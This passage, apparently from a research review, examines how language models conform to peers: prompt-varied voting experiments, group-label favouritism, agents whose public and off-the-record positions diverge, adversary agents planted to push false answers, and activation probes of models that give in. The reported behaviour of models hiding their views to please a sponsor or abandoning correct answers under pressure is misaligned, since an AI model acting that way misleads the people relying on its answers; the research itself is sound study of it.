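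Shu also showed the judges random verdicts with stock justifications, and 89.5% of changed verdicts moved toward the random majority. The judges may have followed these labels even though they carried no information about the program, or they may simply have become more lenient on a second look. Each random label had an 82% chance of being "correct", so when the six labels had a majority, it was "correct" about 99% of the time. Judges that had only become more lenient would therefore have matched the majority almost always.

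Reasons may have contributed little because of Shu's procedure. Each judge saw at most 400 characters of a peer's reasoning, too little to trace a bug through anything but a short program. Shu also had to drop programs for which any judge's response was unreadable, and these were disproportionately the contested ones, where arguments could have mattered most. Agreement is also an indirect measure of whether reasons matter, since a good argument can persuade some judges but not others.

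A more decisive experiment would give one peer a sound argument and several peers an empty one of the same length, then swap the arguments. A model that weighs reasons should follow the sound argument in both cases, while a model that goes by the number of peers should follow the majority. A model that responds only to how an argument looks should respond the same way to both versions.

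## Being observed, evaluated or part of the same group

Peers' votes and reasons can both be evidence of the right answer, so a model that responds to them may only be using that evidence. To isolate normative influence, researchers have to change something that isn't evidence, such as who will see the model's answer, what depends on it, or which group the peers belong to. Deutsch and Gerard did this by seating participants behind partitions and offering theatre tickets to the most accurate groups. With a language model, researchers can do it by changing one sentence of the prompt.

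### A vote on fruit

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. The prompt placed the model in a meeting with 19 others to decide by majority vote whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It assigned the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that the few colleagues it had asked all preferred the other. The model then voted. Bito and colleagues ran each version 120 times and averaged the results over prompts that swapped the two fruits. The conformity rate is the share of votes for the colleagues' fruit.

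They then varied one sentence at a time. The sentences about evaluation and relationships appeared in prompts that already described a named ballot.

| Cue | One version | Other version | Models that conformed more in the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Everyone in the group can see the model's name and vote | The ballot is secret | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5, Llama-3.1-70B |
| Evaluation | The vote will count in the model's performance review | It will not count | All except Llama-3.1-8B |
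| Relationship | The colleagues are regular teammates and will remain so | They are temporary collaborators, new to the model | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 |
| Information | The colleagues have seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting | They have not seen it | All except Llama-3.1-8B |

Models differed in which cues affected them. GPT-5.1's conformity barely changed with the named ballot but rose sharply when the vote would count in a performance review. Llama-3.1-8B responded to none of the four sentences. It ignored even colleagues who had seen the room, so its lack of response to publicity doesn't show that it particularly resists social pressure.

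Llama-3.1-70B voted with its colleagues every time on a named ballot, so its conformity could not rise any further. Bito and colleagues still count it among the models that reacted to evaluation. That is possible only if its conformity fell when the prompt ruled out a performance review, so the result may reflect reassurance from that prompt rather than added pressure from being evaluated.

The 120 runs make the results look more certain than they are. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 ran at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so repeating a prompt does not test whether the effect would hold with a different wording or topic.

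### Speakers with a following

Status within a group is another social cue, which Bito and colleagues tested by adding a record of two earlier meetings, one about the meeting time and one about the colour of a wall. In both, a participant called agent_57 spoke first, several others agreed, and the group adopted the proposal by a wide margin. In the current meeting, a single speaker backed the fruit that the model did not prefer.

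Four of the six models, all but GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, conformed more when this speaker was agent_57 than when it was someone who did not appear in the record. One of the four was Llama-3.1-8B, which none of the earlier cues had affected. The models may have been deferring to status. They may also have taken agent_57's choice as evidence of what the group would like, since its proposals usually won and the decoration was for everyone.

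The last variation tested an irrelevant attribute, shirt colour. The record also mentioned that agent_57 wore a green shirt, and a different participant, the current speaker, wore either green or yellow. Three models conformed more to the speaker in green, one more to the speaker in yellow, and two never conformed to either. If colour made no difference and each of the four responsive models leaned one way by chance, a split at least this uneven would occur more often than not. Bito and colleagues call these results less clear than those for endorsement. The results are too weak to show that influence spreads through an irrelevant attribute.

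### What the secret ballot controls for

The best evidence for normative influence is that four models conformed more on the named ballot than on the secret one. The fruits, the colleagues and the stated preference were the same in both, and whether a vote is visible is no evidence about which fruit would look better. The difference therefore counts as normative influence if the term refers to behaviour, as it must for language models.

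Consideration for colleagues does not explain why models conform more on one ballot than on the other, because the colleagues want the same fruit in both cases. It could explain why models vote for that fruit on either ballot, since colleagues' wishes matter in a decision about a shared room.

The relationship cue is more open to this objection. Temporary collaborators who leave after the meeting won't have to look at the fruit, so their wishes should count for less. The model is also told that it has worked with its regular teammates before, which might be a reason to trust their taste. The evaluation cue is ambiguous too, because the prompt doesn't specify what the performance review rewards. A model might assume that reviewers like agreement, or that a vote with consequences deserves more thought and attention to other people's opinions.

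One problem that remains even for the secret ballot is that the prompt assigned the models their preferences. It gave no reason for liking apples or bananas, so a model could vote for the other fruit without contradicting any conclusion it had reached. The experiment shows which vote a model picks to fit the participant described, but it can't show that an audience would make a model abandon an answer it had worked out for itself.

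Another problem is that the sentence about the ballot may hint at the expected response. A warning that everyone will see the vote suggests a story about peer pressure, while a promise of secrecy suggests that participants are free to vote as they like. Every prompt contained one of the two sentences, so it is unclear whether publicity raised conformity or secrecy lowered it.

Such hints can have large effects. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three open-weight models Asch's line task with five scripted peers who agreed on a wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described a routine group task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt described a replication of Asch's experiment. In these conforming replies, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead, in one case explaining that it was following the group's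 consensus. When invented strings of symbols replaced the lines, naming the experiment raised the model's conformity from zero to 39.2%. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, conformed less than 1% of the time whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

The fruit prompts did not mention any experiment, so their hints were much weaker. But they gave the model a role, which can also produce conformity. When Bose named the experiment and also described the model as warm, cooperative and concerned with group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B's conformity on the line task rose from 0.4% to 46.2%. Some studies make conforming part of the role. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave dissenting agents the goal of sharing their thoughts while fitting in, so GPT-4o-mini's 60% conformity rate there is at least partly obedience to an instruction.

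Bito and colleagues never instructed the models to fit in, but the models could still have been imitating an employee who votes with colleagues in public and more freely in secret. Under a behavioural definition, this would still be normative influence, since the audience changes the vote. But such role-playing may limit how far the result generalises. A model that plays a cautious employee in an office scenario may not behave like one when it checks a calculation alongside other agents and the prompt doesn't mention names or reviews.

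### Publicity on questions with a correct answer

A test of whether an audience can make a model give up a correct answer would use questions that the model reliably answers correctly alone. Every prompt would show the same peers giving the same wrong answer, with the same stated accuracy. The prompts would differ only in whether those peers would see the model's reply.

Two further comparisons would help to interpret the result. Prompts with an audience but no peer answers would show whether publicity changes answers by itself, perhaps by making the model more careful. Prompts in which peers correctly answer questions the model usually gets wrong would show whether publicity makes the model more careful or more conformist. If it makes the model more likely to agree with peers, both harmful and beneficial revisions should increase, but if it makes the model more careful, harmful revisions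 should become rarer.

No published experiment appears to meet all of these conditions, but *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. In its main task, a team could find the correct answer only by pooling clues held by different agents. In each round, every agent responded to the same information in two separate calls, writing a statement for the team in one and answering a private query in the other. The prompt described the private query as visible to no one.

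In a follow-up with four models, agents always had to state their own answer. This made discussion more useful only for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, had already given the same answers in public and in private, so an audience of peers seems to have made little difference to them when there was a correct answer.

This comparison still does not isolate the effect of publicity. Only the statement to the team influences the rest of the discussion, so an agent could have reasons other than wanting approval for treating it differently from an answer to the private query. The comparison also does not distinguish the effect of an audience of peers from that of any other audience.

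Newer models do react to stronger social stakes when there is no correct answer. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had pairs of agents discuss decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When one agent stood to lose something by disagreeing, for instance because it depended on the other's sponsorship, the rate at which its public and off-the-record positions differed rose from about 3% to about 40%. The agents had roles with different priorities, so the problem of role-playing applies here too.

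*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* and *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* both use the term "normative" without varying the audience. The second paper applies the term when a model adopts a word it never produced in 100 attempts to complete a sentence alone. If the word was already one of the model's frequent answers, the paper calls the influence informational.

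That paper tested six models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. When ten participants backed a word the model had produced less often, the share of replies choosing that word rose by 49 percentage points on average. For words the model had never produced, the rise was 30 points if the meaning was close to its favourite word's, 24 if somewhat different, and zero if very different. Weighing evidence would produce the same pattern, and the paper does not claim that the models experience social pressure.

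### Following one's own group

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tested a different social cue, group membership. Its questions had correct answers, so the models, unlike those in the fruit vote, had their own judgments to give up. The study used twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, school and college science questions, and logic puzzles.

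The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly alone. They then showed it the answers of seven scripted peers, who all gave the same wrong letter and no reasons. They told the model its own group in one sentence and labelled each peer with its group. They divided the groups in three ways. In the first, the model belonged to Group Blue and peers belonged to Group Blue or Group Green, with no explanation of the difference. In the second, peers were AI assistants or humans. In the third, peers were models from the model's own family or GPT models.

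The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer. With no mention of groups, they did so 13.3% of the time when they answered immediately and 6.7% when the prompt had them explain their reasoning first.

| Groups | Immediate answer, own group | Immediate answer, other group | Reasoning first, own group | Reasoning first, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
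| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |

Models that gave immediate answers followed their own group 16.7% of the time and the other group 7.6%, averaged over the three divisions. This 9.1-point difference is more informative than either group's difference from the 13.3% baseline, because the baseline prompt also lacked the sentence about the model's own membership. Moving the models from Group Blue to Group Green hardly changed the results, so the models were not responding to a particular colour.

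People show a much larger effect in the same direction. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, which this study drew on, subjects conformed 32% of the time without group labels, 58% when the majority belonged to their own group and 8% when it belonged to another group.

Models conformed more to their own group when one of the seven peers came from the other group and gave the correct answer. Immediate conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, even though the added evidence favoured the correct answer. A correct peer from within the majority's group made no clear difference. The outsider may have discredited the correct answer by giving it, or a single different label may have made the division between the groups more noticeable.

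### Group loyalty or a judgment of reliability

Favouring one's own group could reflect loyalty or a belief that its members are more likely to be right. A model given no other information about its peers might reasonably predict that AI assistants will do better than human volunteers at a logic puzzle. This would be informational influence, even if the prediction were wrong.

Reliability is a less convincing explanation when the groups are model families. For the smaller models in the study, such as Llama-3.2-3B, there was reason to expect many GPT models to be more capable than models of their own family. Shared errors also make agreement within a family weaker evidence than agreement from outside. Yet the models followed their own family more than twice as often as they followed GPT models.

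The effect of the colour labels is even harder to explain by reliability, because nothing in the prompt connected colour to accuracy, yet these labels produced the largest difference, 12.2 points. A model could have inferred that the experimenters gave the two groups different instructions or different versions of the question, so that answers from the other group might not apply to its own. Unless the models inferred this, their response to colour meets the behavioural definition of normative influence.

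Another experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own* replaced the groups with safety credentials. One version labelled peers as safety-aligned or unaligned, and the other labelled them as safety-audited or unaudited. Whatever the peers' label, the model was told that it had the credential itself, that it did not, or neither. The table gives average conformity to a wrong majority across both versions, for immediate answers.

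| The model's own credential | Majority has the credential | Majority lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Has it | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not mentioned | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks it | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Across the first and last rows together, the majority's credential makes a difference of about 14 points, and belonging to the same category as the majority makes a difference of about 7. When the two conflicted, the credential mattered more, as models without it followed peers who had it more often than peers who also lacked it. The credential's effect could well be informational. Although a safety audit does not make a system better at science, the label "unaligned" may suggest that a peer would deliberately mislead.

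The effect of shared membership is harder to explain this way. Within each column, the peers and their credentials stay the same and only the description of the model changes. Models without the credential might have trusted themselves less and relied more on others. That would explain why they followed uncredentialed peers more often, but they should then also have followed credentialed peers more often, when in fact they did so less often. However, almost all of this last difference comes from the version with aligned and unaligned systems. A model described as unaligned might also reject aligned peers because it is playing that role.

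Reasoning before answering reduced the average gap between how often models followed their own group and how often they followed the other group from 9.1 to 2.4 points. It also reduced conformity in general, probably because a model that works through a question depends less on its peers. But the gap shrank in relative terms too. Models followed their own group 2.2 times as often as the other group when they answered immediately, and 1.4 times as often when they reasoned first. The effect of the labels therefore looks more like a habit than a considered judgment about who is reliable. *LLMs Trust Their Own* suggests that models learned this habit from training text, which contains many examples of people who trust insiders and doubt strangers.

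Arbitrary labels may matter less to newer models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models divided ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When the models could not keep any points, the label alone often produced strong favouritism. Its effect was 9.2 points for GPT-5.4, but fell to 4.4 when the model could keep points and so lost any it gave away. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 showed essentially no favouritism based on the label alone in either version. Models also lose nothing by answering a quiz question wrongly, so the labels in *LLMs Trust Their Own* may have had more effect than they would if errors were penalised. But dividing points has no correct solution, so these results are only an indirect guide to how models treat answers.

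Chen also wrote fictitious histories of how the groups had behaved in ten earlier rounds. When the model's own group had consistently favoured the other group, all eighteen models also favoured the other group. GPT-6 Astra, which had ignored group labels when it had no history, gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other after a history in which each group favoured itself. The eleven stronger OpenAI models weighed a peer's own record more heavily than the group's, and gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy insider. These models followed their group's past behaviour rather than its label, unless they had better information about the individual.

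## Private answers and public statements

A social cue can change the answer a model gives in front of its peers without changing the one it would give in private. In people, this gap, called public compliance, is the usual sign of normative influence. Researchers have looked for it in language models by asking each agent twice, once in front of the group and once in private.

### Asking a model in private

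In an early study, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave national identities to agents running on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Groups of five agents debated survey questions about world affairs, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. Each agent also gave its opinion privately before and after the debate.

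Many agents voiced a different opinion in the debate and then returned to their original one in private, which Baltaji and colleagues took as a sign of peer pressure. But in their data, this happened even more often in groups whose members had all agreed from the start, where there was no opposing majority to yield to. Other agents kept the group's opinion in private. Of the agents who began alone against four others, 46% gave a new opinion after the debate, and 88% of these new opinions matched the group's. GPT-3.5-Turbo also sometimes strayed from its assigned role. In a version with collaborative discussions, agents spoke as the wrong nationality in about one message in 200.

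In later studies, researchers usually collect the private answer in a separate call to the model. The model has access only to the text sent in that call, so researchers resend the conversation, ask for the model's own answer, and keep the reply out of the discussion. In the experiments by Mansuri and colleagues, the private call repeated the task, the agent's own clues, the evidence shared so far and the other agents' latest answers.

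Asking for the public and private answers in a single reply requires fewer calls than asking for them separately. Mansuri and colleagues asked separately because they expected a model giving both answers at once to keep them consistent. When they compared the two methods, however, the single reply produced more rounds in which the answers differed, especially in weaker models. The single reply labelled one line private and another public, which may itself suggest that the answers should differ. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for the answers.

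How often agents appear to withhold dissent also depends on which answers researchers compare. Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as withholding dissent if it publicly states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the previous round. This includes agents that changed their minds in between, for example because of new evidence. In the reasoning models, most of the agents they counted gave the majority's answer in private as well. In models other than GPT-4o-mini, real differences between public and private answers appeared mainly when the prompt told agents to value cohesion.

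When the public and private calls contain the same conversation, a difference between the answers shows the effect of the audience. Matching answers are harder to interpret. The model still sees what its peers said, so it may repeat their answer in private because it treats that answer as evidence, because it copies repeated text, or because it takes the question to be about the discussion. Deleting the conversation doesn't solve this. Unlike a person, who leaves the group with a memory of it and a view of their own, the model would have only what it learned in training, so it would give the same answer it gave at the start.

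Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat off-the-record replies as a second output to compare with the public one, not as a better guide to what a model believes. Some researchers examine a model's internal activations instead of asking it, as in *Silent Dissent* (2026).

### Agents that keep an assigned opinion to themselves

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each believes that the others accept it. In a well-known case, Prentice and Miller (1993) found that college students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with drinking. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* tested whether groups of language models behave this way.

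Each of its 100 scenarios had 20 agents running on the same model. The prompt gave 16 of them a private belief that opposed a norm and the other four a belief that supported it. In one scenario, a neighbourhood association considered phasing out petrol-powered leaf blowers. The prompt told the opposing agents that they found the plan too fast and too costly, that the association's president had endorsed it, and that most neighbours seemed to favour it. Eight randomly chosen agents spoke in each of two rounds.

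The table shows how often the opposing agents conformed in public. The second column gives results for a shorter prompt that omits both the sentence about apparent support and the instruction to fit in. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after a new message expressed serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them.

| Model | Conformity, full prompt | Conformity, shorter prompt | Opposition spread |
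|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

For these rates, a program scored each statement by its keywords and counted it as conforming even if it had neither supportive nor critical ones. An agent could therefore count as conforming without praising the norm, just by making a vague remark that didn't object to it. Human readers of 100 GPT-4o-mini discussions found more conformity than the program did (70% against 58%), so the keyword scoring probably didn't inflate that model's rate.

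### Pressure or role-play

Average conformity fell from 85% with the full prompt to 72% with the shorter one. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction and not from the instructions. But the shorter prompt still encouraged silence by labelling the agent's opinion as its private belief and describing who had backed the norm. The instructions for writing the scenarios required this description to make dissent socially risky. In the leaf blower scenario, it included a warning that opponents could look hostile to the environment. A model playing someone with a private objection in such a meeting may keep it private because the scene is written that way.

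Conformity was 88% when a few people had mentioned the norm casually, and no higher when a chief executive or government had imposed it. If the agents were responding to pressure, they should have conformed more when the norm had stronger backing, so the result fits role-play better than pressure. However, the agents might also respond to any stated norm, regardless of who supports it.

Another weakness is that the agents answered the private question only before the discussion, in a call that included no conversation. Their replies show that the models could repeat the opinions they had been given, but not that they kept those opinions after the discussion. The high conformity rates are weak evidence of normative influence, both for this reason and because no comparison varied only the audience. The rates still matter to anyone who uses these models to simulate human groups, since changing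 only the model changed the rate by 30 percentage points.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues come closer to measuring pressure, because they asked for public and off-the-record answers at the same point in the same conversation. When an agent had reason to please its counterpart, the two answers differed in about 91% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% for GPT-5.4, but only 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the added background instead gave the agent more reason to keep to its own role, they differed in an average of 0.5% of turns across all ten models. One agent explained off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence". The audience clearly affected these answers, but the agents were again playing assigned roles.

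### Wrong estimates of what others think

Pluralistic ignorance also requires a mistaken belief about the group. After the discussion, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* asked agents who opposed the norm what share of the group privately opposed it. GPT-4o's average estimate was 49% and GPT-4o-mini's was 66%, but the true figure was 80%. The agents could have based these low estimates on the discussion, but the standard prompt had also told them that others seemed to support the norm.

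The agents' wrong estimate of the group's views can explain only part of their silence, because correcting it did not reliably lead them to speak. In one test, the new speaker reported an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the norm. Opposition then spread in 25% of GPT-4o's scenarios, compared with 48% when a speaker only voiced concerns and 64% when the speaker made the vaguer claim that several people had privately shared those concerns. For Llama 3.3 70B, the poll raised the figure from 9% to 36%, and the vaguer claim raised it to 47%. Kimi-K2.7 responded to neither.

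*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studied these estimates using decisions with a correct answer. In each of 480 scenarios, four copies of a model separately chose whether to proceed with an action, block it or send it for further review. In one scenario, a bank's compliance officer had to handle a $5 million transfer that had passed through several new anonymous wallets, and the correct choice was further review. The copies then saw comments attributed to one another that leaned toward a wrong option without recommending it, such as a remark that the client had supplied all the required documents. Each copy decided again and estimated what the others privately believed.

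All nine models made worse decisions after reading the comments. Accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 78% to 61% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 77% to 29% for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest drop. Depending on the model, 56% to 77% of the agents' estimates differed from what most of the others had decided alone.

Sheshanarayana and colleagues call this a phantom consensus, because the group appears to support a decision that its members had not made privately. But the misjudgment is partly built into the test. The researchers, not the agents, wrote the comments and designed them to suggest the wrong option. They then told each agent in the prompt to base its estimate only on these comments. An agent that understood the comments as intended would therefore conclude that the others favoured the wrong option, which the test would count as an error.

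Misjudging peers also doesn't explain the bad decisions very well. Llama-3.1-8B misjudged its peers in 74% of cases but switched from the correct decision to the suggested wrong one in only 13%. Qwen2.5-7B misjudged them in 56% of cases but switched in 42%. Across the nine models, those that misjudged their peers more often tended to follow them less often.

The drop in accuracy does not show public compliance either. The prompt called the second decision public but did not say who would see it. The main change was the added comments, which discussed the facts of the case, so an agent could have taken them as evidence. When agents saw the decisions their peers had made alone, accuracy returned to about its original level in eight of the nine models. Seeing those decisions may have corrected a false impression of the group. But the decisions were mostly right, so an agent that simply followed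 its peers would also have recovered. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations.

### False answers that agents give only in private

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the reverse of public compliance. Ten agents running on the same model discussed one factual question in a chatroom for 16 rounds. None, one or three of them were adversaries instructed to keep asserting the same plausible false answer. The other agents each had a name and an occupation but no assigned opinion. In one discussion, about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, the correct answer was Amsterdam and the adversaries insisted on Orchies.

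The 143 questions came from three sets of factual questions. Huang and colleagues kept only those for which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, almost never gave the false answer by itself. They tested six models: Hy3-preview, Qwen3.5-Flash, Mistral-Small-3.2, Gemma 4 26B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B. After every round, each ordinary agent answered the question in a separate call that the other agents could not see.

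Without adversaries, 0.6% of the agents ended with the false answer, compared with 44.8% of the ordinary agents when there was one adversary and 60.5% when there were three. The effect of three adversaries ranged from 27% to 81% across combinations of model and question set.

In the discussions with three adversaries, agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. The table divides these turns by private answer. The middle column includes the few messages unrelated to the claim.

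| Private answer | Endorsed the false claim | Ignored it or hedged | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 34.3% | 58.3% | 7.4% |
| True | 2.3% | 35.8% | 61.9% |

Agents that gave the true answer in private almost never endorsed the false one in the chat, so public compliance in the strict sense was rare. Most agents that gave the false answer in private did not endorse it there either, so anyone who read only the chat would have underestimated how far the false answer had spread.

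DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled both the private answers and the chat messages. To check its labels, Huang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabel 200 of the private answers. The two models agreed on 87.5%, and correcting for their disagreements lowered the final rate with three adversaries from 60.5% to 57.8%. The check did not cover the chat messages, which are harder to label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed implicit endorsements, so the 19.7% may be too low.

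In 87.7% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round began, so the gap does not come from agents speaking before they heard the argument that persuaded them.

A more serious problem is that the two questions differed. The private call required a one-sentence answer, whereas the chat instructions encouraged agents to compare views and ask questions. Huang and colleagues reply that agents with the true answer did state their position in most turns, by rejecting the false one. But only a claim that an agent thinks is wrong calls for a reply, so the silent agents may not have been hiding anything. Agents also weren't told that their answers to the private call would stay private, so the comparison does not show how they respond to being unobserved.

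### The agent's own view or a summary of the chat

Huang and colleagues privately asked agents to answer from their knowledge and from what the group had discussed, so an agent could have given the false answer as a report of the discussion. To check this, they repeated the question in a sample of saved conversations with different instructions. In one version, they asked for the answer the agent itself believed and said it was free to disagree with the discussion. In another, they asked only which answer the group had settled on.

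With three adversaries, 58.8% of the agents in this sample gave the false answer to the original question at the end of the discussion, and 53.1% still gave it when asked for their own view. The share was 53.9% when the transcript also hid which messages the agent had written, so the agents were not just being consistent with their own earlier statements.

Some agents distinguished their own answer from the group's. Of those that reported that the group had settled on the false answer, 13.7% gave the true one as their own. Asking for the agent's own view lowered the rate from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4 and from 67.4% to 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so some of their original answers were probably summaries. It made almost no difference for Mistral-Small-3.2 and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's rate by only three points.

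Most of the false answers were therefore more than summaries, but it is less clear that they were beliefs. Before the discussion, without a transcript, only 0.2% of the agents gave the false answer. An agent could see the last five rounds of discussion, which contained 15 messages arguing for that answer when there were three adversaries. Repeated assertions with no named speaker swayed Hu and Qu's small models, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether their adversaries' messages would have the same effect without a speaker. Their agents may have treated the claim as evidence, or the repetition may have made the false answer more likely in some other way. Neither explanation depends on a wish for the group's approval.

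### Why the results point in opposite directions

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies count vague statements. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* counted an agent as conforming if it opposed the norm but said nothing clear about it. Huang and colleagues counted an agent as endorsing the false claim only if it clearly supported the claim. Under the first rule, the agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment that knew the true answer would have counted as conforming in 38% of their turns instead of 2.3%.

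Silence may also have causes unrelated to agreement. In the simulations in *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, 2026), agents privately assessed the situation before competing for a turn to speak. Agents that perceived pressure to stay silent were less willing to speak, but among agents willing to speak, the rules for allocating turns mainly determined who did.

An assigned opinion is likely to persist in private answers because it stays in the agent's prompt, where the model reads it again each time it answers. The model is more likely to abandon a fact it has to recall from training. In Huang and colleagues' chatroom, the prompt did not contain the true answer, so the model had to recall it while reading a series of messages that contradicted it.

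The kind of question matters too. If an agent objects to the cost of a ban on leaf blowers, the neighbours' support for the ban gives it no reason to change its mind, because that support is no evidence that the ban will be cheap. The agent may still have a reason to keep quiet. On a factual question, such as where a painter was born, someone who answers confidently may well be right. But agents also gave way on questions they could answer. Hy3-preview and GPT-OSS-120B could each correctly answer 85% of the questions in one of the sets. After discussions with three adversaries, Hy3-preview's agents ended with the false answer on 25% of those questions, and GPT-OSS-120B's on 80%.

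Huang and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that their adversaries were a persistent minority, while studies of public compliance usually involve a majority. The psychologist Serge Moscovici argued in 1980 that a consistent minority changes people's private judgments more than their public behaviour. The adversaries' side remained a minority in the chat. With three adversaries, about four out of ten messages in an average round favoured the false answer, although between six and seven of the ten agents were either adversaries or gave the false answer in private.

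But people may hesitate to side openly with an unpopular minority, and nothing in Huang and colleagues' prompts penalized doing so. A minority's influence on models is also sometimes visible. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that neutral agents running on Llama 3.2 adopted the rhetoric of a persistently biased minority more than they adopted its position.

Huang and colleagues also paired one adversary with a single ordinary agent, so neither side had a majority. The ordinary agent ended with the false answer in 45.6% of cases, compared with 39.3% for agents in a group of ten on the same questions. The effect of the group differed between models. GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer less often in the group (46%) than one-on-one (83%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so more often (71% in the group, 47% one-on-one). With both models, one persistent speaker was enough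 to change many private answers, even with no group to conform to.

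## What activations show when a model gives in

A private answer is still a reply to a prompt, so it depends on how researchers word the question. In any open-weight model, researchers can also record and examine the activations, the numbers the model computes between prompt and reply. If a model is still working out its own answer while it states the group's, its activations may contain traces of that process.

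### Two lenses

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer uses and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next token.

The logit lens performs this conversion early, on the residual stream of an intermediate layer, to see what the model would say if it stopped there. It often produces nonsense in early layers, because a model may encode a concept differently there than at the end. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the residual stream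 affect the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. If h is the residual stream, J this average and W the model's final conversion, the two lenses compute:

logit lens: W × norm(h)
J-lens: W × norm(J × h)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before the conversion. The tokens with the highest J-lens scores are those the activation would typically make the model more likely to say at some point, even if the model says something else next.

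In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude has to identify the spider to do this, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions it. The J-lens, a tool for finding concepts in a model's activations, detects "spider" partway through the layers. When researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. One limitation of the J-lens is that its basic form only finds concepts that a single token can express.

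### A premise that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou used the J-lens to examine models that had given in to their peers. They first used multiple-choice questions and looked for the letter of the model's own answer in its activations. To check this method, they had a coordinator order the model to report a different letter whatever it thought. The model's own letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases, even though the researchers knew the model preferred it. Failing to find the letter therefore didn't show that a model had changed its mind.

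They then looked for an intermediate step instead of the answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer Madrid, it first has to identify the country as Spain. Three scripted peers all answer Rome, the correct answer to a similar question about a landmark in Italy. Neither the question nor the peers mention Spain, so if "Spain" appears in the activations just as the model begins to answer "Rome", it came from the model itself.

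Ni and Zou tested four open-weight models, each only on facts it knew, meaning that it could complete each step and the whole question. Each model first answered alone, and the peers appeared only if that answer was correct. The retention score is the share of layers, averaged over cases, in which the unstated middle term ranked among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated control term. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data.

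The table gives the J-lens retention scores for cases where the model adopted the peers' answer. For the last two columns, the model's own earlier answer was replaced in the prompt with a note that the model had submitted one.

| Model | Gave in | Retention | Gave in, own answer hidden | Retention, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
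| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
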